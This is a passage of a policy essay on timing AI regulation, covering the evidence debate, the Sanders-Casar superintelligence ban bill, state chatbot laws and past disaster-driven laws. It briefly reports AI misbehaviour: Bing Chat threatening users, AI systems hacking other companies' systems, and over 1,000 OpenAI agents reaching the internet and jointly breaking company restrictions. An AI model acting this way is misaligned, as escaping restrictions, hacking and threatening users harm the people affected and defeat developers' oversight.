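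Lawsuits are also a less reliable source of facts than they appear. Lawyers advise companies against writing down the dangers they notice, because an opponent may later read those notes to a jury. And a court can compensate victims years afterwards, but that doesn't stop an alarmed government from issuing an order in the first week of a crisis.

Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislatures will probably act anyway. They want any statute to expire unless lawmakers renew it (a sunset clause), take effect only once the regulator can enforce it (a sunrise clause), and require a review of whether it worked. They doubt that American legislators will include these provisions, because voters reward visible action and may see a revision as a retreat. There is more reason for this doubt with laws passed after a frightening incident, when voters most want visible action.

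Their point about enforcement has the widest support. A rule that requires audits or safety reports achieves little if nobody in government can understand them. Winter and Bullock agree, but they draw the opposite lesson about timing. They add that officials may not recognise a danger in time, because experts are bad at predicting fast growth. For more than a decade, they note, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off, but the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year.

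### How much evidence, and who produces it

Newsom justified his veto of SB 1047 partly by saying that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, is the best-known academic version of this demand for evidence. It argues that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. A larger group, again led by Bommasani, published a successor in *Science* in 2025.

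Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that requiring a high standard of evidence can stop that evidence from appearing. They divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, such as which kinds of model they may release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report accidents. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because governments use these rules to find out whether there is a problem.

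They list fifteen such measures, from government AI institutes to protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one, its AI Safety Institute. (Several American states have adopted others since.)

Much of their paper explains why existing evidence is likely to understate the danger. Companies publish what suits them. For example, when Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a long run without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its last, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

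Casper and colleagues also draw a comparison with tobacco, citing a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence" that smoking was harmful. They add that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors, including a vice president of Meta, had links to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The article's website later carried a general notice that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

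The omission was a bad mistake in a document meant for legislators, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and the tobacco comparison shows only that people can use a call for evidence as a pretext. The two groups are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Bommasani's group reserves its high standard for highly committal measures, and Casper's group mostly proposes measures that commit a government to very little. The fourth goal of Bommasani's group was a blueprint matching possible policies to different future conditions, which would be useful to have ready when an incident opened a policy window. Casper and colleagues objected that this and the other goals were too vague to tell when they had been met.

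People still disagree about whether companies should have to supply the evidence. Opponents fear that reporting duties will lead step by step to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that it was needed. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because disclosure can also cause alarm, as it did with Mythos. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it.

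Waiting for evidence also means different things depending on what counts as evidence. If only actual harm counts, a government that waits for it will write its rules during the public alarm that follows a salient incident. Ball's version is more defensible because he would act on a demonstrated ability to cause harm, which tests can show before anyone is hurt, as they did with Mythos. But waiting for test results requires having testers in place beforehand.

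It is also unclear who would judge the results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US federal agencies, lists the lack of a single body that can form an expert consensus as one reason AI is hard to regulate. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who cite it to widen the options. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, take on the job of forming a consensus. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference, and Casper and colleagues cite that ranking as a reason to worry about who shapes the evidence.

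## The case for banning some AI outright

Some people think a ban is the right policy for at least one kind of AI, while advocates of early rules and advocates of waiting both see a sweeping ban as a failure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

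In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), whose findings cite the October statement. It would stop companies from building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, in the Guardian, reported that the halt was meant to allow time for strong federal rules. On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

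The September bill did follow prominent incidents. Sanders's office wrote in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

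But the demand for a ban predated the incidents and had circulated for most of a year when the policy window opened, much as Kingdon would predict. A proposal that is ready in advance is therefore not necessarily narrow. Legislators also responded differently to the incidents. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, according to Common Dreams, two other House members introduced one that would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

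### What the bill would prohibit

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September contains three prohibitions, some much blunter than others.

The best-known example is the proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was looser. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

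The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

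The remaining prohibition is a pause on developing any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

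Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. The same report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Not everyone who fears superintelligence supported the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more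 measured approach".

### Why a ban might be the right answer

The main argument is that a ban can be lifted later, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued, for projects such as damming a valley, that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving up some benefit now to keep the option open. European Union food law includes a related idea, the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

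Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would bring 100 units of benefit if it went well and 1,000 units of harm if it went badly, and that it has a 5 per cent chance of going badly. Building it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units on average, so a government that looked only at the average would build it now.

Suppose that a ban gives researchers time to find out whether building the AI would go badly, and that the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 80. If the government lifts the ban only when the news is good, the ban is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 units. That is much better than the 45 units expected from building at once, even though building at once looked like a good bet.

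The result depends on the government lifting the ban after good news. If the chance of that is q, the ban is worth 76q, which is more than the 45 from building now only when q is above about 59 per cent. But if the possible harm is 2,000 units instead of 1,000, building now is worth 95 − 100 = −5, and even a permanent ban is better. So it is reasonable for people who think the stakes are extinction to disregard the risk of a ban lasting too long, but not for people who expect something more like a very bad industrial accident.

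This argument applies better to the October 2025 statement than to the bill. The statement named conditions for lifting the prohibition. The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, and although a later Congress could repeal it, the sponsors have not said what evidence should lead Congress to do so.

Supporters can also argue that a bright line is easier to enforce than a standard. A speed limit, for example, is a rule that an officer with a radar gun can apply, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard that somebody has to interpret afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argued that rules take more work to write and less to apply. An AI company under pressure to release its next model may always find a reason why its precautions are "appropriate", the word used in New York's RAISE bill. A flat prohibition leaves less to argue about. Sanders's office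 made a version of this point when it listed promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their models became too dangerous, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

However, the pause is the only prohibition in the bill that sets a clear limit. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, and an inspector could check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Nobody can measure in advance whether a system will beat people in most domains, and lawyers could dispute what "greatly accelerate" means.

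### Definitions, rivals and lost benefits

Reason raises the problem of definition most forcefully, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors. Their press release stated that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill forbids both, so by the sponsors' description it would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

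One reply is that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late. A petition on the campaign site Resistbot, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The argument works well for a licensing agency, which can publish guidance and change it, but less well for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because people need to know beforehand what is illegal. Some campaigners for a pause avoid this problem by asking for a halt at the current level of capability, which officials can at least test.

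The objection about other countries is more serious, because it attacks the benefit of the ban and not just its wording. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, the country with the ban gives up the gains and still faces the danger. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". (If he is right about the lead, it is a reason to think that a short American pause would be affordable. It is no help to a permanent ban.)

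Sanders responds that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump and Xi Jinping could do the same for AI. The bill would make such agreements US policy and use export controls to slow other countries down. The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. Inspectors could count missiles, but the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. Whether an AI treaty could be verified depends largely on the hardware. A draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. That could work as long as dangerous systems need enormous numbers of chips, and the United States and China would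 have to start it.

Supporters play down the lost benefits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Smaller models would escape the pause, but the precursor ban might still cover some of them, because the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid a toxic molecule also helps someone look for one. In 2022 a small American drug company reported that its software for designing medicines proposed 40,000 possible poisons in under six hours after researchers changed it to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. Read literally, a ban on any system that could "uplift" the design of chemical weapons might cover that software, even though it was tiny by the standards of 2026.

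Dickinson and Frazier fear that any statute could outlast the reasons for it, and a permanent ban with its own cabinet department would be more likely to do so. Supporters can reply that a frightened public has never yet stopped the AI companies for long, while the companies would have hundreds of billions of dollars to gain from ending any ban. They may well be right, since with the whole technology industry working to repeal a ban, someone would probably notice when the reasons for it had gone.

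### How blunt the proposals are

The three measures of bluntness give different results for different parts of the bill. The table also includes the data-centre moratorium and a testing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. As introduced, the testing bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without going through a federal evaluation programme, and would set fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (BillTrack50, 2025).

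| Prohibition | Scope compared with the hazard | Exemptions | Way to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Close for systems able to disempower humanity, wider for those that only outperform people | None in the sponsors' summary | None, since the ban is permanent |
| Precursor ban | Any system with one of six traits, including some already in use | Possibly, if the company removes the trait under federal supervision | None reported |
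| Pause on advanced AI | All development at or above 10^25 operations, dangerous or not | Smaller models | Ends when the new department has staff and rules, with no date |
| Data-centre moratorium | New building for AI of every kind | None for safe uses | Ends when Congress passes a safety law |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Advanced systems that skip evaluation | Any developer that complies | Programme lapses after seven years unless renewed |

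The precursor ban is the bluntest part of the bill. The ban on superintelligence, which got the headlines, is closer to a targeted rule, because it covers roughly the hazard the sponsors have in mind and few people could claim an urgent need for an exemption.

The pause is harder to judge. Its threshold would have covered only a few models in 2023, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. The condition for ending the pause is clear, but few government departments are ever "fully staffed", and new agencies are slow to start work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A pause of two and a half years would be a long time in AI, and a president or Senate that liked the pause could extend it by leaving posts empty.

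If nobody can say which new ability would make a system uncontrollable, it is sensible to restrict systems well before that point, as it was to ground all the delivery robots on the first afternoon. This reasoning supports the pause, which gives the government time to find out. It doesn't support a permanent ban on the six traits, because the ban's scope would stay the same however much officials learned.

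### The calls for a ban after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party's "day 1" agenda should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

Casar soon proposed something smaller. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it might win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill,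 which according to Reason uses the term only once and never defines it. Representative Ro Khanna of California had already planned a similar law. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, his Human Control Over AI Act would bar anyone from building self-improving AI until the federal government had safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal charges.

A ban on self-improvement is narrower than the September bill and targets a mechanism that many researchers fear. Khanna's version, at least, also includes a condition for lifting the ban. But AI already does part of the research at every leading company, so legislators would have to decide how much automation is too much, and there is no obvious threshold. Casar posted in response to a measurement rather than an accident, which is closer to what Ball meant when he said that lawmakers should act on demonstrated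 ability.

The 2026 midterms gave no clear mandate for such bans. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. They talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and hardly any campaigned on the risk of extinction. President Trump would still have to sign any law.

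### What the public fears

Polls found widespread worry about AI well before the incidents of 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reported that 50 per cent of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned. Most of the rise came between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a working product alarmed people without any accident.

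General concern about AI doesn't show legislators what to prohibit. A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, from October 2025, is more specific. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or never build it. But the figure includes both people who want that condition met first and people who want a permanent ban, and the institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it commissioned the survey.

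In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53 per cent of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

### What cities and states have prohibited

Local opposition has had the most visible results. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting proposals for new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large one. Voters in many places considered data-centre questions in November 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that most voted against the projects, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and other local effects.

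No salient incident set off these halts, and the nearest thing to one was a planning application. The St. Charles halt was fairly mild by the three measures. It covered every data centre, whatever its effects, but only in one city and for twelve months. It also had little to do with the safety of AI models. Sanders's national moratorium is blunt because it borrowed this method for a different purpose. Halting construction is a reasonable way to deal with noise, but a very indirect way to deal with a model that deceives its makers.

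The state laws on AI therapy are outright bans. Illinois passed one in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy by chatbot and forbids licensed therapists to let AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, and the law exempts religious counselling and self-help material. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Psychologists' associations had been warning regulators about chatbots that posed as therapists, but no single disaster preceded either law. The Illinois law targets its hazard fairly well, but it bars well-tested therapy chatbots along with bad ones and gives companies no way to prove that their products are safe. Ball suspects that professions will use AI rules to keep out competition, which is hard to rule out here because therapists supported the law and benefit from it.

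The influence of particular tragedies is much clearer with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a lover. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with one, and his mother sued its maker, Character.AI. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's death. Two months later Governor Newsom signed the narrower of two California bills, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed the other, which would have kept children from any such chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed such a ban in Congress the same month.

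Tennessee went further with *TN SB1493* (BillTrack50, 2025), a bill introduced in December 2025 that the legislature passed on 30 April 2026. The original version made knowingly training an AI to encourage suicide or homicide a Class A felony, the category that includes second-degree murder. The same penalty applied to training an AI to develop an emotional relationship with a person, or to simulate a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms. The suicide provision is a targeted rule, but the provision on simulating a human would have covered voice assistants and video game characters, and it was not limited to children.

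California and Tennessee were responding to the same kind of tragedy, and neither had rules for companion chatbots when the lawsuits began. California's governor signed a narrow law and vetoed a broad one, while Tennessee started from a prohibition so wide that game designers could have faced decades in prison. Delay can't explain that difference, because both states had delayed. California had a governor who was willing to veto a popular children's safety bill and had a narrower one he could sign instead.

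## What disasters in other fields did to regulation

California and Tennessee reacted very differently to the same kind of tragedy, and AI's history is too short to show which reaction is usual. Oil, nuclear power, medicine and finance have had many more disasters, and researchers have studied their effect on the law for decades. The questions are whether high-profile incidents change the law at all, and whether the laws that follow them are worse than laws made in quieter times.

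### How often disasters change the law

Birkland calls an earthquake or an oil spill a "potential" focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much political effect it will have. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his definition of a focusing event as slightly narrower than others. It requires that the actual or possible harm be concentrated on a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

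Birkland tried to explain why Congress paid more attention to some disasters than to others. His model used news coverage, deaths and damage, the number of people affected, the groups that spoke up, and their attitude to existing policy. It worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes because, Birkland said in a lecture, there was more politics around earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had a federal programme for reducing earthquake damage, and they discussed it at hearings that were not about any one earthquake. At hearings about a specific earthquake, witnesses talked mostly about relief for the victims. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief whether or not the hearing was about a specific hurricane.

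For earthquakes, people discussed prevention mainly between disasters, which supports the case for early rules. But Birkland's model explains how much attention a disaster gets and doesn't explain whether a good law follows. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many disasters never mobilise enough people to change the agenda, and a single event seldom opens a policy window by itself. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. All eleven dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects, and none tried to prevent another pandemic.

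In 2007 the economist Matthew Kahn tested whether disasters change how individual legislators vote. He studied Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and the Exxon Valdez spill. His data covered 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, considered important. Fifteen were on bills tied to one of the disasters, so Kahn could compare a member's vote on an oil spill bill in 1989 with the same member's votes on unrelated environmental bills that year.

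After a disaster, members of Congress were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on those fifteen bills, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters frightened them into regulating. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8 per cent. Some opponents may have stayed away because they did not want to be seen voting against a bill.

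Kahn attributes the difference in voting to changes in the bills rather than in the members of Congress. Sponsors of disaster bills had voted for the environmental side about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for other sponsors, so they probably wrote more ambitious bills. Once Kahn allowed for sponsors' voting records, the difference almost disappeared. He could not measure how strict a bill was, so his explanation is a plausible inference. A policy window attracts people with strong proposals, but Congress does not have to accept them.

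The disasters also had different effects. Members were 15 points more likely to take the environmental side on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. In 1975 the House voted on removing the limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, and in 1987 on raising it. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the votes. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 supported removing the limit but opposed raising it, and five did the reverse.

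The study has serious limits. It covers five famous disasters and only one chamber of Congress. The League's list also usually leaves out nearly unanimous votes, so the method tends to miss cases where a disaster produced consensus. For example, the House passed its main oil spill bill by 375 votes to 5.

Disasters led to very different kinds of regulation. Superfund, which followed Love Canal, had cost the government about $30 billion by 2000. Bhopal led to a public register of toxic emissions, which cost the Environmental Protection Agency $6.6 million out of a budget of $8.4 billion in 2004. The law passed after Exxon Valdez made companies pay for their spills. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator expanded a scheme, authorised two years before the accident, to station inspectors at each plant. Chernobyl changed little in the United States, where reactors had a different design.

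None of these was a ban, though two restrictions came close. The nuclear regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year after Three Mile Island. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush put much of the American coast off limits to new oil drilling until 2000, and President Clinton later extended the restriction to 2012. Bush had ordered a review of offshore drilling before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but the spill strengthened the case for the restriction, even though it had little to do with tankers.

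*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, compares ten case studies of oil, nuclear and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some disasters, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings, brought no significant change in regulation. Some important rules came without a disaster, such as the 1990 American programme against acid rain. The editors mostly chose cases in which regulation changed, so the book can't show how often disasters lead to change, but it shows how varied the responses are. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014), one of the editors, gave eight examples of types of response, from new disclosure duties to higher penalties and reorganised agencies. Prohibition was not among them, although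 *Policy Shock* includes the German nuclear exit.

Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, examined why some responses are substantial and others cosmetic. He listed first how much a government had already invested in reforms that had been blocked. He also listed the severity of the harm, the presence of clear victims and villains, how close the public felt to the event, and whether similar events kept happening. He noted that the process often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to work out the causes and officials to write the rules. A quick ban is therefore only one possible response, and probably not the most common.

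### Britain's ban on fighting dogs

British writers often cite the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as an example of a bad law made in a panic. On 22 May that year the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, told the House of Commons about three recent attacks by pit bull terriers, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. In the latest, four days earlier, a dog had badly injured six-year-old Rucksana Khan in Bradford. Baker had already banned imports of the dogs and now promised to ban breeding and owning them. The bill later passed through the Commons in one day.

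The Act made it illegal to breed, sell or give away four types of fighting dog. Owners could keep a dog they already had if they registered it in time and muzzled it in public. Police could seize any dog that appeared to be a pit bull, and the owner then had to prove that it wasn't one. The Act didn't say how the ban could end. It covered many gentle dogs and missed most of the dangerous ones. An MP told Baker that pit bulls had carried out only 111 of the 465 serious attacks in London the previous year.

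Allcock and Campbell, in *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act*, examined 99 appeals and High Court cases from 1992 to 2019. In 24 of them, the only offence was the dog's type, and courts had three-quarters of those dogs destroyed. One dog was destroyed because its insurance had briefly lapsed. A 1996 study at a Scottish emergency department found that dog bites had not fallen after the Act and that Alsatians and mongrels were most often responsible.

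The ban has persisted, though in 1997 Parliament allowed courts to spare a dog that was no danger to the public. Ministers kept the list of banned types through several reviews and added the XL bully in 2023. Warburton wrote in a newspaper column, *How to love our pets*, that there were more than 30,000 dog attacks in England and Wales in 2024, and that the new restrictions hadn't vastly reduced the number. One year's total can't show how many attacks there would have been without the restrictions.

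But Britain already had a 1989 law that let courts order the destruction of dangerous dogs, and the government had consulted the public in 1990 about stronger controls. That consultation produced the other main part of the 1991 Act, which punishes the owner of a dog of any breed that is dangerously out of control in public. Allcock and Campbell criticise how courts have applied this part, but the breed ban is the part they want Parliament to abolish. The part that officials had prepared turned out better than the breed ban, which they announced within days of an attack. This is some of the best evidence for the value of preparation, because the same government put both parts into the same law.

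In *Pavlovian innovation, pet solutions and economizing on rationality*, the political scientists Hood and Lodge (2005) analysed how politicians dealt with dangerous dogs. Their title suggests that such a law can be a reflex, a favourite idea that finally gets used, or a way for busy people to save thought. The parliamentary debate has evidence for all three. One MP told Baker that the government would have done nothing if Rucksana Khan had not been injured. The opposition said that the year before, it had proposed everything in Baker's statement and the government had voted it down. Baker consulted animal charities and vets in a single day and reported that they wanted the fighting dogs gone, which made a ban on certain types an easy choice.

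Sources disagree about whether the Act was a panic. *Muzzling the menace* (LCCSA, 2012), from an association of London criminal lawyers, calls the usual story a caricature of a genuine attempt to deal with growing public concern. *Then They Came for the Dogs!* (Hallsworth, 2011) describes a moral panic followed by a knee-jerk response. *Defining Dangerous Dogs* (Parkinson, 2023) connects the treatment of pit bulls to a long British habit of associating certain dogs with working-class men. If Parkinson is right, a better dog law in 1990 might not have prevented the ban, because many people disliked the owners as much as the dogs.

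### The American drug law of 1962

The United States responded very differently to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries had prescribed to pregnant women. About 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. A 1938 law allowed her to do this, but if the FDA did not object to an application in time, the company could start selling the drug.

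Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. To lower prices, his 1961 bill would have limited drug patents. It would also have required companies to prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of the bill. In July the Washington Post published Kelsey's story, and in October President Kennedy signed a stronger version that both houses had passed unanimously.

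The new law ended automatic approval and required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug did what its maker claimed. It also strengthened the FDA's control over drug trials and made companies report side effects. It did not ban any class of medicines, and it left out the proposed limits on patents.

The law did not fit the disaster very well. Thalidomide was unsafe but worked well as a sedative, so the requirement to prove effectiveness addressed Kefauver's concerns more than Kelsey's. The requirement was still useful. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found more than a thousand to be ineffective.

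The law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing or late medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rule. Drug research productivity had fallen in both countries but further in the United States, so the law probably caused only part of the decline there.

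Advocates of early rules can fairly treat this as their best case, although more than a draft bill was already in place. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials had begun asking for evidence of effectiveness during the 1950s, so the law confirmed much of what the agency already did. The agency had also just prevented a catastrophe, which gave Congress a reason to strengthen a regulator it trusted rather than bypass it.

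### Sarbanes-Oxley and the ready-made proposals

A proposal that is ready before a crisis can also be a poor one. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the House had passed by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Federal regulators had supervised the accounts of American public companies since the 1930s, so this was not a case of delayed regulation either.

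The legal scholar Roberta Romano criticised the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She examined four of its requirements: fully independent audit committees, a ban on auditors selling certain other services to companies they audit, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of the accounts by top managers. All four ideas predated the Enron scandal. Reformers had wanted most of them for years, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had tried to restrict auditors' consulting work in 2000 but settled for less.

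Romano then reviewed the research available when Congress voted. Most of it found no sign that independent audit committees or limits on auditors' non-audit work made accounts more reliable. Congress paid almost no attention to this research, which she blamed on the speed and mood in which it acted. She wanted the requirements to become optional, and in later work recommended sunset clauses for laws passed in a financial crisis.

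Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that the research was less one-sided than Romano had suggested, that later studies were more favourable, and that the Senate had held extensive hearings before it acted. In 2012 John Coffee disputed the idea that calm produces better financial law. He argued that ordinary investors are scattered and badly organised, while banks and accounting firms lobby all the time. In his view, only a crash gives investors enough influence to pass reforms, and the industry weakens those reforms once attention moves on. If he is right, waiting for a calm period would mean getting either no law or one that the industry had written.

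The costs are easier to establish than the benefits. Another section of the Act required companies to check their internal financial controls and have an auditor confirm the result. Regulators had expected companies to spend an average of about $91,000 a year on their own part of this work, but a survey of large firms found total first-year costs above $4 million. In 2007 regulators relaxed the requirement, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research and found that it did not settle whether the law as a whole was worth its costs.

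The evidence therefore doesn't show that Sarbanes-Oxley was a bad law, but the replies don't refute Romano's point about preparation. Kingdon's theory predicts that officials will adopt whatever proposal is ready, whether or not anyone has tested it.

### Germany's nuclear exit

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and an eighth that was already out of service stayed closed. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

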